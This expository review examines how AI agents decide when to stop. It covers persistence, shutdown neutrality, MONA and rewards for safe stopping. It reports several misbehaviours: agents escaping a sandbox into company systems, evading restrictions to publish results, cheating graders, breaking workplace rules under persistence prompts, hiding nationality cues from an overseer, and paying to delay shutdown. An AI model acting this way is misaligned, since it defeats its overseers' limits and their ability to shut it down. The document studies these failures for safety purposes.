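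*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalises responses that come close to the maximum length. It applies the full penalty to wrong answers and a smaller one to correct answers to hard problems. This gives a model some incentive to stop when it isn't making progress, but only near the limit.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the company Cursor, describes a penalty on tokens, tool calls and turns that rises more slowly as they add up. After x units of effort, the penalty for each further unit is proportional to (1 + kx)<sup>−q</sup>, where k and q set the shape of the curve. If k is 1 and q is 0.5, that penalty falls to a tenth of its starting value after 99 units. This suits hard tasks that need hundreds of tool calls, but it also means that the longer an agent has been stuck, the smaller the penalty for trying again.

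A length penalty doesn't necessarily limit the number of attempts. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), a coding agent earns 1 if its patch passes every test and loses some reward for writing too much in a single turn. The agent can keep taking turns without incurring the length penalty as long as each one is short. *Bench2Robust* includes impossible tasks in its training but gives no bonus for correctly stopping on them, and it doesn't claim that its agents learned to stop from the reward.

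### Training with longer limits

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter model to use websites, with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 steps per attempt and a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The agent trained with the 5-step limit often quit too early in tests that allowed 30 steps. The agent trained with the 20-step limit learned more slowly, and at first it tended to go back or try random links as if these moves earned reward.

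In a larger experiment, an agent limited to 10 steps took fewer and fewer steps as training went on, and it succeeded on 59.1% of the test tasks. An agent limited to 30 steps began to explore aimlessly and succeeded on 45.2%. An agent whose limit rose from 10 to 30 during training succeeded on 64.8%. The training method kept only attempts judged successful, so the agents never learned from attempts in which they gave up.

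The limit clearly affected when the agents stopped, but a longer limit didn't ensure that they stopped for the right reason. An agent trained with the rising limit had to find a software project created in 2022. It found one from 2021, wrote that the project didn't meet the criteria, then submitted it anyway and stopped.

Longer demonstrations can also make an agent more persistent, even without any reward for outcomes. For *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger model's work at a command line. All four learned from the same 59,407 runs, but the researchers cut the runs off at a different length for each copy: about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. With the shortest limit, the training data included the endings of only the short runs.

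The copy trained on 4,000 tokens tended to stop too soon after something went wrong, while the copy trained on 16,000 was better at finding the fault and trying again. On a task to repair an old program's build, successes rose from 2 in 8 attempts to 7 in 8. But on a task to collect data from a web page, the 8,000-token copy succeeded all 8 times and the 16,000-token copy only 5. When it failed, the 16,000-token copy often had a working program, noticed a minor formatting flaw, and then either kept correcting it or broke the program.

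This is somewhat like eating past fullness, although the agent had seen a flaw to fix. The pattern is also uneven, since the 12,000-token copy succeeded only 3 times on the web page task, fewer than the 16,000-token copy. With eight attempts per task, such differences could easily be due to chance. Across all tasks, the four copies made 78, 97, 111 and 110 successful attempts, so the longest demonstrations brought no further overall gain.

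### OpenAI's long-running models

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. When earlier models ran into restrictions in their test environment, they stopped and returned to the user. This one "often kept trying", sometimes by looking for ways around the restrictions. In one test, it spent an hour finding a way to publish its results on a public website, although its instructions allowed only an internal channel. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

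OpenAI doesn't say how often this happened. The new model may have differed from its predecessors in ability as well as persistence, and a weaker model may stop because it can't find anything else to try. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped them behave as intended for longer. Some of the apparent persistence could therefore have come from forgetting a restriction.

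OpenAI's second account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026), describes how its agents broke out of their isolated environment during cybersecurity tests in July and into systems belonging to OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it appeared impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Per task, they came up about 47 times as often as the others.

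Some of this imbalance would arise even if the agents weren't unusually persistent. An agent that solves its task can submit its answer and leave, so most agents still running after a long time are stuck. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the discussions, but they had more time to do so.

The technical report also describes training tasks that were accidentally impossible. In May, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach, and it spent a long time looking for a solution. Another agent was instructed to do something its tools didn't allow, found an unintended way to do it, and earned a reward. An agent that stops and reports such a problem earns nothing unless the grader also rewards well-judged refusals. With enough of these tasks, agents could learn to try harder when they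 meet an obstacle. OpenAI now plans to reward stopping safely.

Other agents kept working after they had an answer, many of them for days. Most had obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check whether they had found it in the intended way. The grader made no such check, so the extra work couldn't have raised their scores.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supports this account. Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research analysed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They too found that agents with impossible tasks could produce the answer but expected the grader to reject it.

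### Lost satiation or an unmet goal?

An agent has lost something like satiation only if it keeps working after it believes it has met its goal. The agents that worked for days after they had the answer don't fit this description, because they believed they hadn't met theirs. If their goal was to pass the grader, having the answer wasn't enough. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, they had no grounds to drop that goal until they believed that they had passed or that they never could.

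For the agents that had the answer, this explanation fits better than lost satiation. But it relies on what the agents wrote, and a model can write a plausible reason for continuing that isn't the real one. An experimenter could check by giving such agents convincing evidence that the grader looks only at the answer. If they then submitted it at once, they had been working toward a goal they thought was unmet. If they found some new doubt and kept working, it would become more likely that they had lost satiation, or that they were checking endlessly because they could never be sure they had finished.

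No such explanation is needed for agents that never found an answer, because they still had an unsolved task and a large budget, and their training had probably rewarded persistence. The same goes for the model in OpenAI's July account. Some agents in the August account also took on goals from one another, so they might have kept working even after finishing their own tasks.

The tendency to give up seems to have weakened, but giving up is different from satiation. An animal that leaves an empty bowl has given up while still hungry. We would expect the same pattern in the repeated-attempts example, because an agent rewarded only for success is never rewarded for giving up.

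### The missing comparison

Early quitting on long benchmarks such as *SkillHorizon* is evidence against this weakening. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped there after 11 of 81 pages. It was also involved in the July incident, although the internal research model was responsible for most of the activity. The same model can apparently quit early in one setting and persist in another, so persistence must depend partly on the task, the harness and the budget.

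Training on long tasks could teach an agent to persist, but an agent given a task much longer than any it trained on might stop where its training tasks usually ended. Shen and colleagues' 5-step agent fits this pattern, but that doesn't show that the models in *SkillHorizon* quit for the same reason.

To find out, researchers would need to compare training runs that differ only in task length. Shen and colleagues changed the step limit but not the tasks, Dang and colleagues changed how much of each demonstration the model saw, and OpenAI compared different models. Researchers could instead train two copies of one model on tasks built from the same simple steps, with 10 steps per task for one copy and 1,000 for the other. Both copies would be rewarded only for the final result. A second pair could train on the same tasks with a small penalty per step.

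All four copies would then face tasks that were already finished, unfinished but possible, or impossible. If the copies trained on long tasks kept working after confirming that a task was finished, the training would have weakened something like satiation. If they stopped promptly on finished tasks but took longer to abandon impossible ones, the training would have weakened only their tendency to give up.

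## What happens to stopping when an agent persists across tasks?

After finishing a task, many agents now move on to other work, keep notes on what they did, or start again without a new request. Developers call all of these agents persistent, but the model's decision to stop has a different effect in each.

### Four kinds of persistence

An agent can persist by spending a long time on one task, as OpenAI's long-running model does. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from serving what it calls a long-lived setting. A long task has one objective and ends when the agent settles it, even if that takes days. A long-lived setting, such as a user's computer, outlasts every task the agent does there.

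A harness can also make a model persist by sending it back to work whenever it stops, as GitHub's autonomous mode does.

Other agents sleep between tasks. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that "always-on" describes only how such an agent seems to its user. The agent is asleep most of the time, using no tokens, until a message, a scheduled job or a signal from another program wakes it. It then does the task, saves a record of what happened and goes back to sleep. Anthropic calls each stretch of work a run. The model works in the same loop as other agents, so its decision to stop still ends a run.

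An agent can also keep going without any task. The Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) describes a harness, built with MIT, that repeatedly prompts a model for its next thought, given its earlier ones. A message from a person joins this stream of thoughts, and the agent decides whether and when to reply. The model still stops, although the Laude Institute describes the agent as never asleep. A run ends when the model's reply contains no commands or when the model marks its work as final, and by then the next run is already scheduled.

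| Kind of persistence | What happens when the model stops | What starts it again |
|---|---|---|
| One long task | The episode ends | Nothing |
| A harness that sends the model back | The loop continues | A message telling it to carry on |
| An agent that wakes on events | The run ends and the agent sleeps | A request, a timer or a signal |
| An agent that never pauses | The run ends | The next run, which follows automatically |

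In August 2026, Gizmodo reported on code for an unreleased "Persistent mode" in OpenAI's Codex, which would apparently keep the agent working until the user put it to sleep. A related feature would have the agent create follow-up tasks for itself when it finished a job.

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call an agent always-on if stored information from its earlier work affects what it does now, however long it runs. Those records can include a list of open tasks and promises, so a goal can outlast the run in which the agent took it on. If an agent finishes a job but leaves it on the list, a later run may repeat it. Ding and colleagues warn that old records can override what an agent currently observes, because nothing marks them as expired. They examined 435 works and found that researchers had paid more attention to storing and retrieving such records than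 to correcting or deleting them.

### Is waking up like getting hungry?

An always-on agent alternates between work and rest, much as an animal alternates between eating and not eating. An animal gets hungry again because its body keeps using up the last meal, even during sleep. But the model isn't running while the agent rests, so no need can build up inside it, and something outside it has to restart it.

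How much an agent's waking resembles hunger depends on what wakes it. A message from the user is just a new request. A timer goes off on schedule, whether or not the agent has anything to do. The closest match is an event triggered by a problem, such as a test that began failing overnight. The agent repairs the code, goes back to sleep and wakes when the code breaks again, like the Mars rover that recharges whenever its battery runs low. But it is the code that needs repair, not the agent, and separate software detects the problem.

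Dou and colleagues want agents to detect more of the changes that could affect later work and turn them into limited jobs. If a procedure keeps failing after a program's interface changes, for example, the agent gives itself the job of revising the procedure. That job ends once the procedure works again. The agent would then serve a maintenance goal through a series of achievement goals, each with its own ending. The paper presents a framework and illustrates it with a case study, so it offers no evidence on how reliably agents would stop after each job.

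In animals, satiety determines the gap before the next meal. An agent that schedules its own wake-ups could show something similar if it slept longer after finishing a job than after leaving one undone, and the difference would appear in its wake-up log. Headlong leaves little room for such a gap. On its first day, the Laude Institute's agent sent a colleague an unrequested review of eight old branches of code, then wrote again ten minutes later to correct its own count. The correction was useful, but it meant the agent had returned to the review soon after finishing it.

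### Telling a model to carry on

Designers who build a harness to send a model back to work assume that the model stopped too soon. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the model has good reason to stop. It contains 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent can fully complete its task only by breaking a rule. In one, the agent has to release a payment that has only one of the two signatures it needs. The people who could give permission are away and the agent has no way to ask them, so the right course is to do what the rule allows, stop and report what remains.

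Each scenario came in three versions. In the first, the rule appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to. In the second, the user stated the same rule in the request. The third had no rule, to check for agents that were too cautious. The researchers also wrote two variants of every version, with different names, amounts and wording.

The researchers tested 12 open models in 13,968 runs. They ran every task with a rule both with and without persistence. In the persistent runs, the system prompt included an instruction to work until the task was complete, and the user's message included one not to leave anything unfinished. If the agent stopped early, the harness sent a prompt to reread the request and keep going, up to six times. Each of these prompts began with a marker identifying it as coming from software, not the user.

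| Where the agent found the rule | Rule broken without persistence | Rule broken with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Violations rose in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position, and the rise was statistically significant in 14. In 98.3% of the persistent runs that broke a document's rule, the rule had appeared in a command's output before the agent first used a workplace tool, so ignorance of the rule explains very few of the violations.

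The agents in this experiment stopped with the goal still unmet, which resembles dropping a goal for a good reason and is not satiation. Another model reviewed 180 runs in which agents had stopped without persistence but broke the rule with it, and in 88% of them the agent cited the rule or the missing approval when it stopped. Most decisions of this kind held under persistence. Without persistence, agents complied with the document's rule in 67.8% of runs, and persistence reduced this by 11.4 percentage points, or about a sixth. For rules in the user's request, it reduced compliance by about one twenty-fifth.

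In 439 pairs of matched runs, the agent broke the rule only when it was told to persist. Half of these violations came before any re-prompt, when the agent had only the instructions from the start of the task, so re-prompting could not have caused them. The other half came after at least one re-prompt. Some of the 439 differences are probably due to chance, because each task ran only once per condition. The overall rates imply that in about 85 other pairs, the agent broke the rule only when it was not told to persist.

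In a separate set of runs, the harness sent the marker alone whenever the agent stopped, without telling it to continue. In 23 of the 24 combinations, violations didn't differ significantly from those in runs without persistence. The marker alone therefore seems to do little to undo a model's decision to stop, whereas telling it to continue can. The reviewing model found that the agent had mistaken a re-prompt for permission in only 4 of the 91 violations it examined from runs with a re-prompt.

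The marker comes close to the neutral message that would test whether a model is inclined to continue after its final answer. But the tasks in those runs were unfinished, and Lee and colleagues report violations rather than how much work the agents resumed. The full set of persistence instructions did raise the median number of tool calls per run, from 22 to 41.

These results concern persistence that comes from prompts. Models responded very differently to the same instructions to persist. GPT-OSS-120B broke 64.9% of the rules in documents without them and 89.7% with them, while GLM 5.3 broke only 1.0% even with them. Much of that difference must come from the models themselves, presumably from their training. But Lee and colleagues used a single harness and did not test any model trained for long runs. A model trained to persist might carry on without being told to, and permission to stop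 might have less effect on it.

### A business that would not close

A model can also treat its work as finished when the harness provides no way to end it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business. Each began with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, and had to order stock, fill the machine and set prices. A run lasted 2,000 messages unless the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

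In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock products that had not yet arrived. It also acted on the false assumption that the business would fail after ten days without sales. After about 18 simulated days, it announced by email that it was closing the business. The simulation kept charging the fee, and the model, which treated the business as closed, tried to contact the FBI. Whenever the model replied without using a tool, the harness sent a message telling it to continue.

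Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, the agent was allowed to drop its goal because it believed that success had become impossible. That belief was false, but the loop would have continued even if it had been true, because the agent could stop trying but had no action that led to a terminal state.

In other runs, activity declined without any announcement. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its last sale 82% of the way through a run and Gemini 2.0 Pro 16% of the way through, while the one human who tried the task sold products until the end. The agents also used fewer tools as time went on, and o3-mini spent periods only waiting for the next day. These models date from early 2025 or before, and many failures came from errors such as forgotten orders, so the end of sales is poor evidence that a model thought it had finished. Running a business is a maintenance goal, which these agents may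 have been bad at pursuing.

The more recent *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis over long conversations, also reports that agents took on average 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a session than early on. The paper's explanation is simpler than fading appetite. Agents explore the data and write code early, then reuse that work. They also check less, so early mistakes can survive. When the researchers reset the environment partway through, agents that had been doing badly improved and agents that had been doing well got worse.

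### Agents with no task

If finishing a task leaves a model with nothing to pursue, a model without a task should do nothing. Researchers who tested this found that the models did a great deal, though the test harnesses encouraged activity.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each for ten cycles. Whenever a model finished a response, the harness called it again with its earlier notes. Seven of the 18 runs turned into projects, four into experiments on the model's own thinking, and seven into philosophical reflection on its nature. In one project, OpenAI's o3 invented a variant of an ant-colony algorithm, analysed it mathematically, wrote code for it and ended the tenth cycle planning to fix the bugs. All three GPT-5 runs became projects, and all three Claude Opus 4.1 runs became philosophical reflection.

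None of the models went silent, but Szeider's prompt described them as designed for "continuous exploration" and told them to choose what to explore, which is a task, though a vague one. One Gemini run reported a "sense of accomplishment" after settling on its purpose, but then chose its first topic and kept working.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours, with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour, the island and each agent's context reset, but the agent's notes remained. The agents built towers, climbed hills, invented games and ran experiments. They didn't pursue one objective for the whole 30 hours, as a maximiser might.

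Here too, the harness prompted the agent to continue whenever it ended its turn, and a file in its workspace described it as curious and easily bored. Some agents rested anyway. After building a spiral galaxy out of blocks, one wrote that it was resting at the galaxy's edge, then answered each reminder with a single full stop and did nothing else. This was about as close to stopping as the loop allowed. Cloos and colleagues call such periods "resting" because the agents often described them as deliberate breaks.

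One agent chose what to draw in a way that resembles how an animal tires of a food it has just eaten. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, it read a list of the shapes it had already made, chose one that was missing and laid it out in blocks. A model without such notes will readily do the same job twice. Here the record of past work made repetition less likely, although the instruction to be easily bored may have contributed as much. Cloos and colleagues already had a method that could separate the two effects. To find out what the agents had learned, they deleted all mention of particular techniques from the agents' notes, and the matching abilities declined. The same method could be used to delete one drawing from the list and see whether the agent makes it again.

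Some agents are designed to start another task when they finish one. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that sets its own tasks and persists after solving them. Its activity after finishing is therefore better evidence about the harness than about any appetite in the model. The same is true to some extent of all these agents, since none of them could end its loop permanently. A fairer test would give the agent a command to end the loop permanently and a prompt that neither encouraged nor discouraged using it.

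### Training without episode boundaries

The models in these experiments had mostly learned from separate episodes, and a harness then joined their work together. In the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that agents learn from long streams of experience instead of short, separate interactions. The essay does not test how this would affect stopping.

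A more modest approach is to train agents on tasks in sequence. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, describes *No Reset*, a 2026 paper by Romain Froger and colleagues. They turned two established agent tests, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences in which files, conversation history and earlier mistakes carried over from one task to the next. Agents were less reliable on these sequences than on separate tasks. Training on such sequences made them more reliable, including on kinds of task they hadn't trained on. Voss gives no figures for these results, and reliability across a sequence doesn't measure whether an agent stops at the right point in each task.

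Training an agent on several tasks with a shared time limit could teach it to stop sooner than training it on one task at a time, because checking finished work leaves less time for the next task. Suppose the agent could use ten more steps either to raise its chance of success on the current task from 95% to 99% or to get a 50% chance of solving the next one. Checking adds 0.04 to its expected reward and moving on adds 0.5, so training would favour moving on.

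But a sequence also lengthens the period over which training rewards the agent, so the agent could gain by using one task to prepare for a later one. A goal that had been beyond the episode would now fall within it, and the agent's situation after finishing a task could now affect its reward.

Robots offer a clearer example of why developers would accept this. *CRONOS* (2026) compares robot-control models trained on separate episodes with models trained without stopping between tasks, then has each carry out four tasks in a row. The two kinds did about equally well on the first task. On the second, in sequences they had met in training, the results were:

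| Control model | Success after episodic training | Success after non-episodic training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 26% | 40% |
| SpatialVLA | 18% | 33% |

By the fourth task, non-episodic training had nearly doubled OpenVLA's success rate and tripled SpatialVLA's. An agent that starts over after every success gets little practice dealing with the conditions its success leaves behind. But the tasks in this test still had separate goals, so the robots had to finish one before moving on to the next.

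Some training environments have no task that an agent can finish. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes Lifelong Hopper, in which a simulated robot keeps moving while its target speed changes. The robot's body isn't reset at each change, and no signal marks a new task. The robot can match the target speed for a while, but doing so never completes the task. Training like this could teach an agent to adjust to new demands without giving it any practice at stopping.

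### An internal drive to stop

In all of these systems, people or software outside the model decide what it works on and when another run begins. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) proposes moving part of that control into the agent. A component called the artificial id would decide whether to continue a pursuit, lower its priority, stop it or switch to another. A language model, which Shkolnikov calls the ego, would then work out how to act on the decision. The id's drive would carry over between tasks and adapt as circumstances changed.

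This would give an agent a lasting internal state that affects what it pursues next, which finishing a task does not provide. Shkolnikov hasn't built or tested the combined system. The experiment uses a simulated bacterium with no language model, and it tests only whether a useful drive can develop without anyone specifying a goal.

The bacterium moves around a virtual dish. In the worlds where it has to use its senses, a controller with 20 adjustable numbers steers it. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down 20 times more slowly near food. When that lifetime expires, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over the same body. No controller receives a reward or any information about its remaining lifetime, but those that stay near food last longer and leave more copies, so selection favours them, as the outer loop favoured cooperation in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

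The results depended on the information available. At first, a rough signal guided the body toward the food, and selection produced a constant backward push that kept the body just inside the feeding zone without any sensing. A hand-built controller that used the senses did better. When Shkolnikov made the rough signal out of date, the controllers learned to use their own food sensors, and the population's share of time near food rose from 3.4% to between 68% and 86%. When the left and right sensors were then reversed, a population that could no longer adapt moved away from the food, while one that could still adapt learned the new arrangement.

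The constant push is a small version of the boat that circled for points, since selection kept a trick that worked instead of the steering Shkolnikov intended. Shkolnikov warns that a lasting drive could carry unwanted behaviour from one task to the next in the same way, and would keep permissions and hard limits outside the drive's control. The experiment also doesn't test learning when to leave, the part of the proposal that matters most for satiation, because more time near food was always better for a controller.

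## Can stopping be trained or built in on purpose?

To make an agent stop at the right point, a developer can change its reward, shorten its training horizon, change its preferences, or have the harness check the work when the agent says it has finished. Step costs and length penalties also change the reward, but they discourage useful work as well as useless work.

### Paying for a safe stop

After the July incident, OpenAI announced it was expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent handled a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which graders that check only for success do not.

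It is difficult to choose how much to reward a safe stop. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task if the task is sound and no chance if it is broken. The table compares the agent's expected rewards for trying and for stopping under two possible graders.

| Chance that the task is broken | Keep trying | Stop, if every stop earns 0.5 | Stop, if only stopping on a broken task earns 0.5 |
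|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

A grader that rewards every stop teaches the agent to quit whenever its chance of success is below 50%, including on many hard tasks it could have learned to do. The stricter grader makes quitting worthwhile in the first row but not in the second.

However, the stricter grader only works if developers can identify the broken tasks, and repeated failure doesn't prove that a task is broken. Some of the tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved in the July test may just have been very hard. Developers could solve this by breaking working tasks themselves, for example by deleting a file the agent needs, and training on both versions. An agent that quit only the broken version would then score higher than one that quit both or neither.

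OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* has a section headed "Persistence is valuable, but can amplify misalignment", and a developer who rewards stopping too heavily loses useful persistence. OpenAI's August account gives no results for the new graders, so it is unclear how many solvable tasks they would lead models to abandon. The closest evidence is discouraging, because when Gloaguen and colleagues told coding agents that they could leave code unchanged, the agents also left more half-fixed bugs alone. But those agents were only given an instruction. Training that rewarded them for telling a finished job from an unfinished one might work better.

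Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model already shows sometimes, and some of OpenAI's agents showed restraint during the incident. They read the unauthorised message board, judged the break-in unethical and declined to join it. OpenAI doesn't say whether they also stopped working on their own tasks.

### Shortening the horizon

MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, is a form of the myopic training that Ngo criticised. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state s<sub>i</sub> learns to choose the action a that maximises the expected return:

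r(s<sub>i</sub>, a) + γr<sub>i+1</sub> + γ²r<sub>i+2</sub> + … (up to the end of the episode)

Under MONA, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises:

r<sup>I</sup>(s<sub>i</sub>, a) + r<sup>A</sup>(s<sub>i</sub>, a)

Here r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward, and r<sup>A</sup> is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the result.

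Under MONA, an action gets no credit for later rewards, so the agent gains nothing by prolonging an episode to collect them the way the racing boat did.

*MONA* tests the method in Camera Dropbox, a small grid where the agent can tamper with the device that ends its episode. The agent earns 1 for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should deliver only one. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then deliver both. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the step penalties total at most 0.5, and the reward for a second box outweighs the extra steps whenever there is time to deliver it.

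Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated how often agents did this from data that the original team had released, then tried a less perfect overseer:

| Training method | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

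The first two rows confirm the published result but don't replicate it, because they come from the original training runs. The overseer in the second row was perfect because the researchers derived its approval from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced it with classifiers trained to recognise intended and unintended behaviour. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it rarely did the task either. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. An agent that can hardly get one box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned overseers are safe.

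The main objection to MONA, which Ngo pointed out, is that it makes systems less capable. AlphaGo, a program that beat a champion at the board game Go, once made a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer scoring each move would probably have marked it down. The researchers argue for using MONA on future agents that could cheat in ways nobody would notice. They don't recommend it for today's systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct most cheating.

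Sometimes the lost reward is only what the agent would have gained by cheating. In another experiment, a language model summarised loan applications, then accepted or rejected each one from its summary alone. In the invented data, an applicant's finances predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model scored about 0.4 when trained with MONA and higher with ordinary reinforcement learning, where it learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. The hints also appeared under MONA when the researchers based their approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it. The method therefore depends on overseers who judge a step before they know its result.

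MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as a false but convincing report that a job is finished. The researchers argue that overseers can catch such cheating more easily than a plan spread over many steps.

### Agents that don't mind how long they run

An agent with work left to do has a reason to prevent people from shutting it down. Elliott Thornley wants agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains Thornley's proof that these requirements are hard to combine. If an agent expects to do better by staying on, it will make a press less likely. If it expects to do better by shutting down, it will press the button itself. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent reliably leaves the button alone only if it has no preference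 between staying on and shutting down.

One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens in the end, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad points out that some natural solutions reject this assumption. His dog, for example, picks up something disgusting on a walk but drops it when he asks. An agent might similarly want to continue but stop on request. The dog isn't sated and would eat the thing if nobody objected.

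Thornley's own solution keeps the assumption but gives the agent no preference between running for a short time and a long one, meaning that it chooses between them at random. For any given running time, the agent should still prefer better results to worse ones.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to behave this way. Thornley was part of the team. In one of their grids, the agent has time to reach a coin worth 2. If it first presses a button that delays shutdown, it can reach a coin worth 4 instead. It plays the same grid 32 times without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, a coin earns:

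reward = λ<sup>a − (i − 1)/k</sup> × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, k is the number of lengths available, a is how many times it has already chosen that length, and λ is 0.9.

The fraction c/m makes both lengths equally attractive, because the best short run earns 2/2 and the best long run earns 4/4. Pressing the button and then taking the smaller coin earns only 2/4. The rest of the formula discourages repetition. In the second round, the best coin earns about 0.95 if the agent repeats its first choice of length and about 1.05 if it switches. If it chose the long run every time, the best coin would earn only about 0.2 by round 32. The agent can't deliberately alternate, because it doesn't remember its earlier choices. It does best by choosing each length half the time and always taking the best coin for that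 length.

The team later trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on multiple-choice tasks with the same structure. Before training, Qwen chose the longer run with 99.5% probability and Llama with 78.9%. Afterwards, both probabilities were within two percentage points of 50%.

The models also faced a kind of choice that was not in their training. Suppose a model can accept an even chance of a short run that scores 4 or a long run that scores 10, for an average of 7. Or it can give up 1 point to make the long run 90% likely, so that a short run scores 3 and a long run scores 9, for an average of 8.4. A model that maximises its average score will give up the point. A neutral model won't, because doing so lowers its score whichever length it gets.

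| | Qwen before training | Qwen after | Llama before training | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

The training clearly affected choices it hadn't covered, but a 30% chance of delaying shutdown is still high. A model with that chance at each of five independent opportunities would delay shutdown at least once 83% of the time. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown when delaying didn't lower its score, or even when it raised the score for every length, so it may have learned to avoid delay rather than to be indifferent to it. Multiple-choice answers about scores are also weak evidence of what an agent would do in the middle of a real job.

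Thorstad objects that solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance. The coin example shows how this could happen. An agent that always pressed the button would collect 4 coins per round, while a neutral agent averages 3. Cullen and colleagues give both agents the maximum score for usefulness, because they compare each agent's coins with the most available in a round of the length it chose. By that measure, their neutral grid agents did 11–18% better in unfamiliar grids than agents with an ordinary reward, but the measure doesn't count the coins a neutral agent gives up by not always pressing the button.

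The researchers reply that real-world agents can rarely choose exactly how long they will run. When the length is uncertain, a neutral agent should act as though nothing it does can change its chance of shutdown at any moment. It would still have good reason to work well in the time it had. The researchers have not yet tested whether neutral agents are as useful by ordinary standards.

### Agents that want to shut down

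Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an agent shutdown as its final goal. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) develops the idea and describes two ways to get useful work from such an agent. Developers could make shutdown hard to achieve and give the agent a second goal to pursue if it fails. Or they could promise to shut it down once it has done a reasonable job, which would give it a reason to work. If the agent were more powerful than expected, it would use that power to switch itself off. Martin and colleagues hoped for a similar effect from negative rewards.

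One objection is that the agent might do something terrible to get itself shut down. It might destroy everything around it, or first create other powerful AI systems to keep it off. It might also misbehave until its developers shut it down. Making shutdown easy would remove the reason for such measures, but then the agent would shut itself down before doing any work.

An agent that presses its own shutdown button fails Thornley's requirements. Thorstad drops the requirement that rules this out, because people might welcome an agent that shut itself down before causing a catastrophe. That is a good reply if the agent simply presses the button, but not if it causes harm while getting itself shut down.

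*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the opposite failure. Steps toward shutdown are useful to an agent whose goal is to shut down, so training might lead it to treat those steps as goals in themselves. It could then stay on indefinitely to keep taking them.

Shutdown-seeking has less evidence behind it than neutrality does. Cullen and colleagues list three approaches to the shutdown problem that have experimental support, and it isn't one of them.

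### Asking for evidence of completion

Changing the harness can have a large effect on a model's behavior without new training. OpenAI found in a cybersecurity test that its production ChatGPT harness and system prompt could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. The test doesn't measure whether models stop in the right place, but a harness can also control stopping directly.

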